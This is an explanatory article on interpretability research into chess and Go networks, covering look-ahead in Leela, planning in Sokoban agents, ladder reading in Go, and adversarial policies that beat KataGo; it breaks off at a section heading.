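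The other puzzles showed the same pattern on average. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third half-move lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding that landing square, the landing square of the first half-move and the altered square. Patching these comparison squares lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because, in any one puzzle, a square could have the largest effect by chance.

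The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply would not make White's first move any worse. This makes sense, because a sacrifice that works against the best defence also works against weaker ones.

### How the later square influences the first move

For h4 to affect the choice of the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6. In this transformer, 360 components called attention heads carry information between squares. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, every head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other.

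When the researchers patched the heads one at a time, a head in the twelfth layer had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third half-move's landing square to the first's. This is one of about 1.5 million such weights that the network computes for each position. Setting it to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

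Many other heads link squares in the pattern of one piece's moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads for knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They thought that a rook head might help work out what a rook would attack from a square it had not yet reached. To test this, they took puzzles whose lines continue past the third half-move. They blocked the information leaving the square where that half-move lands, but only in the heads for the piece that lands there. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The network's choice therefore depends on what a particular piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

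The researchers trained a probe to predict the third half-move's landing square from the network's activations, given the landing square of the first. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

### What the puzzles leave open

The 92% comes from a selected set of puzzles, so it does not measure how often Leela foresees the next moves in ordinary play. The set included only puzzles that the network solved, because the researchers could not have known which line to look for after a mistake. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) has since repeated the tests on puzzles where the network finds the right move and then discards it. Each puzzle in the set also had one clear line of play, and most involved sacrifices. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two half-moves landed on the same square, usually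 because the opponent captured the piece that had just moved there. Where the two squares differed, nearly all the effects were weaker, and the special weight in the twelfth layer mattered less than the rest of its head.

The habit account could also explain the knight example. The network might have learned that a knight check is good if it draws the h-pawn away while a rook can reach the h-file. This pattern would involve h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it. The best evidence against this explanation is that the same few components have similar effects in thousands of puzzles with different pieces on different squares. A list of special cases would not need a shared route from the later square to the earlier one. But a general routine for combining a move with its follow-up could reasonably be called either a very flexible pattern or a short look-ahead, and the experiment doesn't settle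 which name is better.

Disturbing the network's representation of a future move changes its present choice. Of the four accounts, only the look-ahead account predicted this. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along a single line. They did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search, and they do not know the exact procedure it follows.

### Longer lines and rival moves

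*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh half-moves, with about 2,200 extra puzzles for the longest lines. Patching the fifth half-move's landing square affected the first move in most kinds of puzzle. Patching the seventh's had a small effect, and a probe could read that square only slightly better than from a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh half-move is near the limit of this network's look-ahead.

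The effect depended heavily on which half-moves landed on the same square. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece the solver had just moved and the solver's next move landed on a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It almost vanished when the solver's next move landed on the square where the opponent had just moved, as in a simple recapture. Cruz found the same ordering for the third and fifth half-moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. The network therefore seems to apply one mechanism at several distances rather than a separate rule for each.

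The parts involved are specialised, however. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. In some kinds of puzzle, no single head stood out. Leela's network seems to have several tactical routines for different situations, whereas a conventional chess program applies one search procedure to every position. The habit account could therefore still be partly right, but the habits would have to include ways of representing later moves. Cruz also found that probes could read the opponent's replies with high accuracy, even though patching those replies had no clear effect.

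To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and had a clear continuation after both. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. In many of them, patching the landing square of the third half-move in one line raised the probability of the first move in the other.

This result would be expected if the network compared the two lines, but there is a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so when two moves share most of the total, anything that lowers the probability of one tends to raise the other's. The result shows that the network can represent follow-ups to two different moves in the same position, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The effects were also small, and the four groups of puzzles for which Cruz reports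 results contained 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz accepts that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Patching a chosen square can only test an idea the researcher already has. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead tried to break down the whole computation of BT4, a newer Leela network, into parts that people can label. They trained a substitute for each main component of each layer. Each substitute has 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active on any one square. Because so few are active at a time, many stand for something recognisable, such as an enemy knight or the squares an enemy rook defends along its row.

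The researchers then switched off features one at a time and recorded how the probability of a given move changed. They also measured how the important features affected one another. The result for each candidate move was a diagram of causes, which they call a reasoning pathway.

For the knight sacrifice on g6, the pathway contains features that represent the h7 pawn's defence of g6 for Black, others that represent a rook attack from h4, and a late feature that carries information from h4 back to g6. Lin and colleagues found much the same process as Jenner and colleagues, using a different method and network. This makes it less likely that the original finding resulted from how the puzzles were chosen and altered.

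The pathways of a position's two most likely moves shared 7.05% of their important features on average, and 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move. Lin and colleagues call this use of separate pathways parallel reasoning. Some of the separation comes from the network's design, because Leela scores each move from its own starting and landing squares. Moves that started from the same square shared more of their features, 13.7%. Separate pathways show that the network evaluates several moves at once, which it must do to give every legal move a probability, but they do not show how far ahead it looks along each one.

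Such an evaluation can go wrong, as in one position where White can checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture on g7. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. They tested this by removing the pawn and, separately, by leaving it on the board and switching off the feature that registers it.

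| White's move | Original position | Pawn on g2 removed | Pawn feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The network's features encoded the main elements of the checkmate, including that White's bishop supported the attack on h7 and that Black's rook on f7 did not defend the square. When the researchers copied the signal for the rook's defence onto h7, the probability the network assigned to the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

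The cause of the error is less clear than the table suggests. Lin and colleagues think that the g2 pawn made the queen and king appear safe, so the network favoured a cautious move. But when they strongly suppressed a feature they associate with the queen's protection, the probability of the checkmate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the pawn's influence must take some other route. Whatever the route, a learned association outweighed a correct tactic one half-move deep. A tree search would correct the error the first time it tried the queen move.

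Such failures are rare. Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of Lichess puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. A checkmate in five takes nine half-moves, two more than the limit Cruz estimated for the older network. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether BT4 looks further ahead than the older network or recognises many long combinations from their opening moves.

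### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

Better evidence that a network can make long plans comes from Sokoban, a one-player game in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that runs the same three layers three times before each step and keeps its activations from one step to the next. It learned by trial and error, without any search program, whereas Leela's networks learned to match the results of searches.

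Bush and colleagues say a network plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those sequences influence what it does. To look for such sequences, they trained simple probes to read from the network, for each square, whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction. When they drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

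The researchers then tried to change the network's route. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could be pushed along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers added numbers to its activations that, according to the probes, meant "never go here" along the short route and pointed towards the long one. At the most responsive layer, the network then solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of trials for walking and 80.6% for the box. With random changes of the same size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

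The evidence for evaluation is less direct. In some levels the network first represented an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately as it waited. During training, the network began to benefit from such waiting at about the time the probes could detect its plans. Bush and colleagues describe the process as a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

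In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They found the plan in particular channels, which are grids of activations with one number for each square. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later move right. Connections between neighbouring squares extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that the network can switch to an alternative.

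When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to 37 channels without plans lowered it by 10.5 points. Some channels predicted moves more than ten steps away, up to the end of the level. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes. Memorising typical solutions would not easily explain this. The researchers also found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

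These results show that training can produce planning of some length in a network that nobody programmed to plan, but not that a chess or Go network plans as far. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan doesn't have to account for anyone else's replies, and a box's route is easy to represent on the grid. The Sokoban network can also continue a plan from its previous step, whereas Leela's policy network, as tested, starts afresh on every position and must finish within 15 layers.

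### How a Go network reads a ladder

A ladder is a long forced chase across the board, which makes it the obvious place to look for deep look-ahead in Go. Following one across the whole board can take about 60 moves, according to *How LZ reads out ladders* by the Go player xela. The chase normally ends at the edge, where the attacker captures the fleeing group. But if a stone of the group's own color, called a ladder breaker, lies in its path, the group can connect to it and escape.

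In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) studied how the raw network of Leela Zero, the open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, distinguishes ladders that work from ladders that a breaker stops. The network's input includes no information about ladders. Du made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except that one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. On average, the network gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

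Patching showed that much of this difference passes through one of 256 channels. Du copied that channel's activations in the first five layers from the run with the breaker into the run without it. This accounted for 79.9% of the difference in log probability, lowering the ladder move's probability from about 40% to about 6% even though the breaker was not on the board. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%.

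The network reaches this judgement early. In Leela Zero, which has 40 layers by Du's count, information spreads by at most two points per layer. In one of Du's examples, the breaker was so far away that its position could not affect the ladder move before about the fourth layer. The channel already distinguished the two boards by then, so the network had used too few layers to work through the chase move by move. It more likely checks whether a stone lies somewhere along the ladder's diagonal track. Du found that the channel looked almost the same after one attacking stone was moved so that there was no longer a ladder. The channel therefore seems to register a possible breaker, while other parts of the network determine whether there is a ladder.

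Human players use a similar shortcut when they look along the diagonal. It reduces dozens of forced half-moves to one question about the shape of the board. The network can answer that question without representing the moves in between, so a long sequence does not require equally long look-ahead. But the shortcut has limits. Du used ladders of only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less accurately. Du attributes this to the rarity of long ladders in real games, since players see the outcome and stop. A procedure that followed the chase move by move should depend less on how often each length came up in training. The network also has separate mechanisms for the four directions a ladder can run, which a person would treat as the same.

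Experiments of this kind would be less informative with KataGo, because its network does not have to read ladders itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists the network's full input, which includes one grid marking the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder and three marking the stones that a ladder could capture, now and on the two previous turns. A conventional program works these out before the network runs, so part of the calculation behind KataGo's "first look" at a position happens outside the network.

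### From forced lines to quiet moves

All the chess evidence concerns short lines in which one side has little choice. Move 37 did not begin such a line. AlphaGo took the nearby point Q10 at move 63, 26 half-moves later, and Lee could have prevented that in many ways. Cruz's limit of about seven half-moves comes from one network and one game, so a Go network may be able to look 26 half-moves ahead, but neither the chess puzzles nor the ladders are evidence that it does.

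Of these examples, the sacrifice most like a quiet move comes from Lin and colleagues. White could keep an advantage only by moving a knight to e5, though a player rated above 2100 might have developed a bishop instead. BT4 gave the knight move a probability of 42.7%, the highest of any move. The pathway included features for a specific follow-up, a later queen check on f7, and for two lasting advantages, an open file for a rook and room for the bishop. If this reading is right, the network combines a short look-ahead with a judgement of the position, as it would have to for a move whose benefit comes much later.

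KataGo's network learns to predict the winner, the final score and which player will own each point at the end of the game. Wu added the last two predictions because they give more precise feedback than the result alone. If the network misjudges one corner, training can correct its forecast for that corner. The network's judgement of a position could therefore include the prediction that a stone on the side will help secure a distant area, without representing any of the moves that lead there.

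The methods that worked in chess look for a specific future move, and a quiet move does not provide one. Researchers could solve this problem with KataGo or Leela Zero, whose networks are public. They would choose positions where the raw network prefers a quiet move and have the full engine play several hundred games from each. They could then find points that one side occupied at least 30 half-moves later, and much more often after the quiet move than after its best alternative. They would also need a second version of each position, in which changing one distant stone removes the later benefit but leaves the area around the quiet move unchanged.

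If the raw network looks ahead to the later moves, patching it at the points where they occur should affect its choice far more than patching it at other points the same distance away, and a probe should be able to recover the order of those moves. If it relies on a general judgement of the position, the effect of patching should be spread over the whole area whose ownership is at stake, with no special role for the points where play later occurs. If it relies on habits tied to local shapes, changing the distant stone should often leave its preference for the quiet move unchanged, even when the full engine no longer recommends that move.

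Move 37 would be a poor choice for this experiment. AlphaGo later used Q10 and P7, but Q10 is next to P10, and P7 is only three lines away. Patching either point would disturb the network's representation of the immediate surroundings as well as any plan. The experiment needs quiet moves whose benefit appears on another part of the board.

Chess endgames would allow a stricter test, since tablebases give exact results. Researchers could choose positions with few pieces in which only one move wins and checkmate is more than 50 half-moves away, then change one detail so that the move no longer wins. They would know which moves were right in each position, which nobody can know for a quiet move on an open Go board.

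## Right moves that the network finds and then discards

Most of the evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles that the network solves. In thousands of other puzzles, the right move has the highest probability partway through the network, but the last layers favor a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) described this pattern in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using the same 15-layer Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They tested explanations for it in a much expanded version of the paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

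### Reading a move from an unfinished computation

A policy network normally computes its move probabilities from the activations of its last layer. The logit lens applies the same final step to the activations of an earlier layer, to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. (A logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability.) The method can work because all the layers revise one shared description of the position. Each of Leela's layers also rescales that description, so Sandmann and colleagues passed the activations through the remaining layers with everything except the rescaling switched off.

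Researchers developed the lens for language models, where it is not always reliable. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in some models it often returned the input word in more than half of the layers. Even where it worked better, it gave certain words more probability than the final output did, so they warned against treating its readings as beliefs that the model updates on new evidence. They instead train a small correction for each layer that brings the layer's prediction as close as possible to the final one. This would not suit Sandmann and colleagues, because it would tend to remove the disagreements they wanted to study.

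Chess allows a more direct check, because anyone can play games with the moves that the lens reads off. Sandmann and colleagues treated each layer as a separate player and had every pair play 400 games. The rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 993 after the sixth, but only to 1,117 after the twelfth. Over the last three layers it rose to 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268. The same players ranked in roughly the same order when run as bots on Lichess. The steep rise begins in the layer that contains the attention head Jenner and colleagues had identified as carrying information about later moves.

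The middle layers may be doing more useful work than their ratings suggest. The lens detects only information in a form that the final step can already use, so a layer's rating does not reflect the work it does to prepare information for later layers.

### From captures and checks to a sacrifice

In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black checks with a knight on g3, White takes it with the h-pawn, and a black rook gives checkmate on h6. The lens shows that the top-ranked move changes several times before Leela's final output.

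| Layers completed | Six captures together | Queen check on g1 | Rook to h6 | Knight check on g3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 42.6% | 22.7% | 2.6% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 17.2% | 49.0% | 9.4% | 19.0% |
| 13 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| 14 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 49.2% |
| 15 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 87.6% |

The early layers favour captures. The next layers favour first a queen check that loses the queen for nothing, then the rook move that belongs at the end of the combination. The knight check becomes the clear favourite only in the last two layers.

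These reversals also occur outside puzzles. In 10,000 positions from games between computers, the ranking of moves in the middle layers had little in common with the final ranking, and the match improved only in about the last three layers. In the GPT-2 language models that Sandmann and colleagues used for comparison, the ranking approached its final order almost steadily from layer to layer.

### Forgotten puzzles

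Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if Leela ranks the right first move highest after some intermediate layer but not at the output. To collect hard examples, they filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done. They required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves, so that it could finish the combination after the right first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. Because of this selection, the numbers don't show how often Leela forgets a good move in an ordinary game.

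In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them, the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. Sometimes the margin is tiny. In one example, a queen sacrifice on b1 has 57.0% after 14 layers and a pawn move to b5 has 8.9%. The last layer changes these to 36.0% and 36.1%, so the network chooses the pawn move.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output is higher for the position after the right move than for the position after its replacement. This is compatible with the network choosing the replacement, because it makes that choice from the puzzle position, before either move is played. In that position, the value output gives the player to move only a 21.6% chance of winning on average, which rises to 75.6% after the right move.

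Leela learned from its own games, so its low starting figure makes sense as a forecast for players like itself, which would usually miss the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the win estimates after every legal move, weighting each by the probability that the policy gave the move. The result was 23.0%, close to the value output's direct estimate. The right move contributed more than half of that 23.0%, although the policy gave it a probability of only 16.9%.

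### Look-ahead that still works

To check whether failed look-ahead could explain the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier patching tests on them. The landing square of the third half-move still influenced the first move. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, its effect was larger than 95% of the effects from random squares. A probe predicted that square correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

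Showing that look-ahead put the right move in the lead is harder. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move led after 14 layers. They cut the single weight in one attention head that carries information from the later landing square to the earlier one. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights instead. Cutting a similar weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

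These are lower bounds, since the information could have travelled by other routes. But the right move kept its lead after both cuts in more than half of the puzzles, and in some of those the network may have recognised a familiar kind of sacrifice rather than looking ahead. The tests show that look-ahead often survives in forgotten puzzles and that it sometimes, though not necessarily always, produces the solution that the last layers reject.

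### Steering away from safe play

To find out what overrules the right move, Sandmann and colleagues measured the kind of move that each layer prefers. They used Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, because its hand-written formulas give separate scores for such things as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. A layer's preference for one of these concepts is

Σ p(m) · Δc(m)

where p(m) is the probability of move m after that layer, Δc(m) is the change in the concept's score when a player makes the move, and the sum covers all legal moves. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers leaned towards making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The last layers shifted towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

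A shift that occurs at the right moment may not be the cause, so the researchers tested this by intervening. Using ordinary positions, they found the direction in the activations that most increased the network's final preference for a concept. They then pushed the activations along or against this direction, in the same way for every position, and ran the remaining layers.

The most effective push made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. With this push applied after the fourteenth layer, Leela solved 92.5% of 10,000 general puzzles, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large forgotten set, which had not been used to choose the setting. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

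The 129 losses show that caution is sometimes right. Aggressive moves are usually right in puzzles, and the solutions to 98.3% of the forgotten ones begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost any push towards forcing moves should raise the score. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which the right move had never led at any layer, so it can't have worked there by restoring an earlier lead. A tournament between the steered and unsteered networks would show how much steering hurts ordinary play.

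Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the safety concepts were just proxies for types of move. Among Stockfish's concepts, those that better distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves tended to be more useful for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than this relation predicted. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better. This counts somewhat against the safety explanation, because king safety is the closest of the four to what a chess player would mean by caution.

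Steering near the start of the network gave better evidence that late layers override the right move. Steering after the third layer recovered 240 forgotten puzzles but hardly changed the right move's probability in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the last layer. The steering mostly weakened the final rejection of the move rather than producing a stronger solution earlier.

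The evidence for a late preference for quieter moves is therefore good, but it is less certain that the preference is for safety itself. Stockfish 8's formulas only roughly approximate what the network represents, and nobody has worked out how its layers produce the preference. Four other Leela networks also find and then discard correct puzzle solutions, but the cause has been tested in only one network. The missed checkmate that Lin and colleagues examined in BT4 also points to too much weight on defence, though they could explain only part of that error.

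### What training and search would have chosen

To test whether the training was at fault, Sandmann and colleagues checked whether Leela's own search also rejects these sacrifices. They ran the search from self-play on every forgotten puzzle, with the original training settings. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so the policy would have learned to favour the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did. The network seems to have applied a preference that works in ordinary games to positions where that preference is wrong.

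The last layer still helps overall. Moves read off after 14 layers solve 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles but fail on 23.3% of the solved ones, which are far more numerous. Across both sets, stopping one layer early would lower the success rate from 73% to 68%. Rating sacrifices lower in general is also sensible for a network that looks only a few half-moves ahead, because a sacrifice usually loses the game if the network has overlooked a reply.

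In the full engine, search makes up for most of the harm done when the network discards right moves. The researchers compared the normal engine with one whose priors came from the fourteenth layer.

| Search limit (positions) | Forgotten puzzles, normal priors | Forgotten puzzles, priors after 14 layers | Solved puzzles, priors after 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
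| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Because of the last layer, the search has to examine more positions to find a move that the network had ranked first before that layer. The extra time is small in practice, since at AlphaZero's speed 2,048 positions take about a fortieth of a second. But to recover the move, the search relies on the value output rating the position highly as soon as the move is played, which may not happen when the benefit is fifty half-moves away.

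### Skill settings and deeper layers

Researchers can also change a network's choices by changing its input, without directly altering its weights or activations. Monroe and colleagues describe Maia-3, a network that predicts human players' moves and takes their rating as an input. It represents the rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play. At a rating of 700, the strong list makes up 14% of the mixture, and at 2,500 it makes up half.

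Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3's eight layers in turn and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to those with larger effects. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the skill setting from 700 to 2,500 moved this average deeper by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece. The average rose at each of the 18 steps between the two settings.

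Litman compares this shift to deeper layers with the finding of van Opheusden and colleagues that people plan further ahead as they improve, but a layer does not correspond to a half-move of lookahead. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper, even though the network became less likely to play the blunders. Checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, whereas the longer ones should have shifted further if the deeper layers were needed mainly to follow longer lines. Sacrifices shifted no more than the best other move in the same position.

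Litman attributes this to one early head that does a basic job at every setting and more specialised later heads that contribute more as the setting rises. For knight forks, two of these later heads end up with 30% of the total effect. The results come from one size of Maia-3, although first tests on a smaller and a larger version agree.

A lower skill setting does not seem to erase what the network represents. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, an earlier network of the same family, in positions where it blunders at low settings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, and the probes were right about 96% of the time at every setting.

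The researchers then retrained only the step that turns the last activations into moves. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In a separate test, they left the final step unchanged and strengthened features linked to the relevant concepts, which raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features.

Like Leela, Maia-2 can output a bad move even when its activations contain information that supports a better one. However, the retrained step had learned from the right answers, so its success shows that the activations contained enough information to choose the best move, not that Maia-2 had already chosen it. The logit lens needs no such training, so the forgotten puzzles are stronger evidence that the right move had ranked first earlier in the network. The two networks also err for different reasons, since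 Maia-2 learned to reproduce the mistakes of weak players and Leela learned to win.

### The output as a compromise

In a forgotten puzzle, the raw network's short look-ahead may favour a sacrifice while its general preference favours a quieter move, and the output shows only the balance between them. People often call this output the network's intuition, as if it were a single judgement, but part of it comes from working through consequences, which intuition is not supposed to require. Simon's idea of recognition fits the general preference better than it fits the whole output.

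Look-ahead and habit earlier seemed to be rival accounts, but the network can therefore use both when evaluating a single position. Its discarding of correct moves supports the habit account most, because if the network relies on habit, a preference learned from ordinary games should sometimes override a correct tactic.

A low prior is also poor evidence that a network has missed a move. In the forgotten puzzles, the right move's median probability was 26.2% after 14 layers and 15.9% at the output. AlphaGo gave move 37, at P10, a prior of one in ten thousand, but we can't tell from that figure whether its middle layers favoured the move. If they did, the last layers were right to suppress it, because the network was trained to predict human moves. KataGo's networks would be better for studying the move. If the lens works on them, it could show whether they favour P10 from the early layers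 or only near the end.

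## Positions where learned judgement fails

In most forgotten puzzles, a short search recovers the move that Leela's network discarded. But KataGo still misjudges some Go positions after an hour of search, although a person who had played for a few months might see the danger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found such positions by training a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

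### An opponent trained against one engine

The second program, called the adversary, has a network and a tree search like KataGo's. In self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Wang and colleagues also changed the search so that, at KataGo's turns in the tree, it samples a reply from the policy of KataGo's own network. The adversary therefore learns moves that work against KataGo, even if a better reply would refute them.

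The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program. They therefore trained it first against an early KataGo network, then against stronger networks and longer searches as it improved.

The first adversary exploited the way the game ends. Play stops when both sides pass, and the rules KataGo was using count any stones left on the board as alive, even hopeless ones. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against the raw network because KataGo passed while such stones still kept its territory from counting. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

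Repeating the training against the amended KataGo produced a more serious attack, which also worked against the normal version. This training used about 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 rounds | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million rounds | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million rounds | 50 | 72% |

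The researchers estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any person when it runs 128 rounds of search per move. Ten million rounds take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The adversary plays badly, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A public server where it played more than 2,300 games ranked it as a novice, and a member of the team who was new to Go beat it.

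Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and repeated the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat a newer version by two games to one, but with a two-stone advantage. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and built solid territory.

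### How the ring attack works

The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround KataGo's ring of stones at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

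Other engines share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong open-source engine. These rates are low, but one of the researchers pointed out in the 2023 discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it was running 100,000 rounds of search per move.

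More search helps when the capture is close. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to save the game but chose the wrong move after 1,600 rounds of search. With 500,000 rounds, it chose correctly in eight of them. But an adversary trained against longer searches set slower traps, which raised the average distance from KataGo's last chance to the capture from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million rounds, it still chose a losing move after a billion. As with Lee's wedge in game 4, the likely reason is that a search cannot correct the value network until it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

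### What changes inside the network

To isolate the effect of the ring, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. In one pair, changing the color of a single stone broke the ring. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect which groups would live or what the best next moves were, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

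The researchers then compared the activations for the two boards. The 25th layer looked much the same on both, but two or three of the 256 channels in the 26th differed across the whole board. These channels also changed most when KataGo received extra training on rings. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control test where another gap had already broken the ring.

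These channels may not be where the error starts. Networks with and without the extra training first differed clearly at around layer 16, and differed more at layers 21 and 22. The researchers also did not patch the channels from one board into the other, so they showed that the activations change with the ring, but not that these changes cause the misjudgement.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed a cause in the 2023 discussion. In a network like KataGo's, each layer passes information mostly between neighbouring points. Such a network could count a long group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a group close to capture appears safe. A conventional program can make the same mistake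 if it doesn't mark the points it has already visited.

A correct method would need extra memory to track those points. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would hardly reward the network for learning such a method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right. As evidence, Wu noted that the error disappears after an edit that breaks the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded. This shows that the ring matters, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

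### Three attempts at a defence

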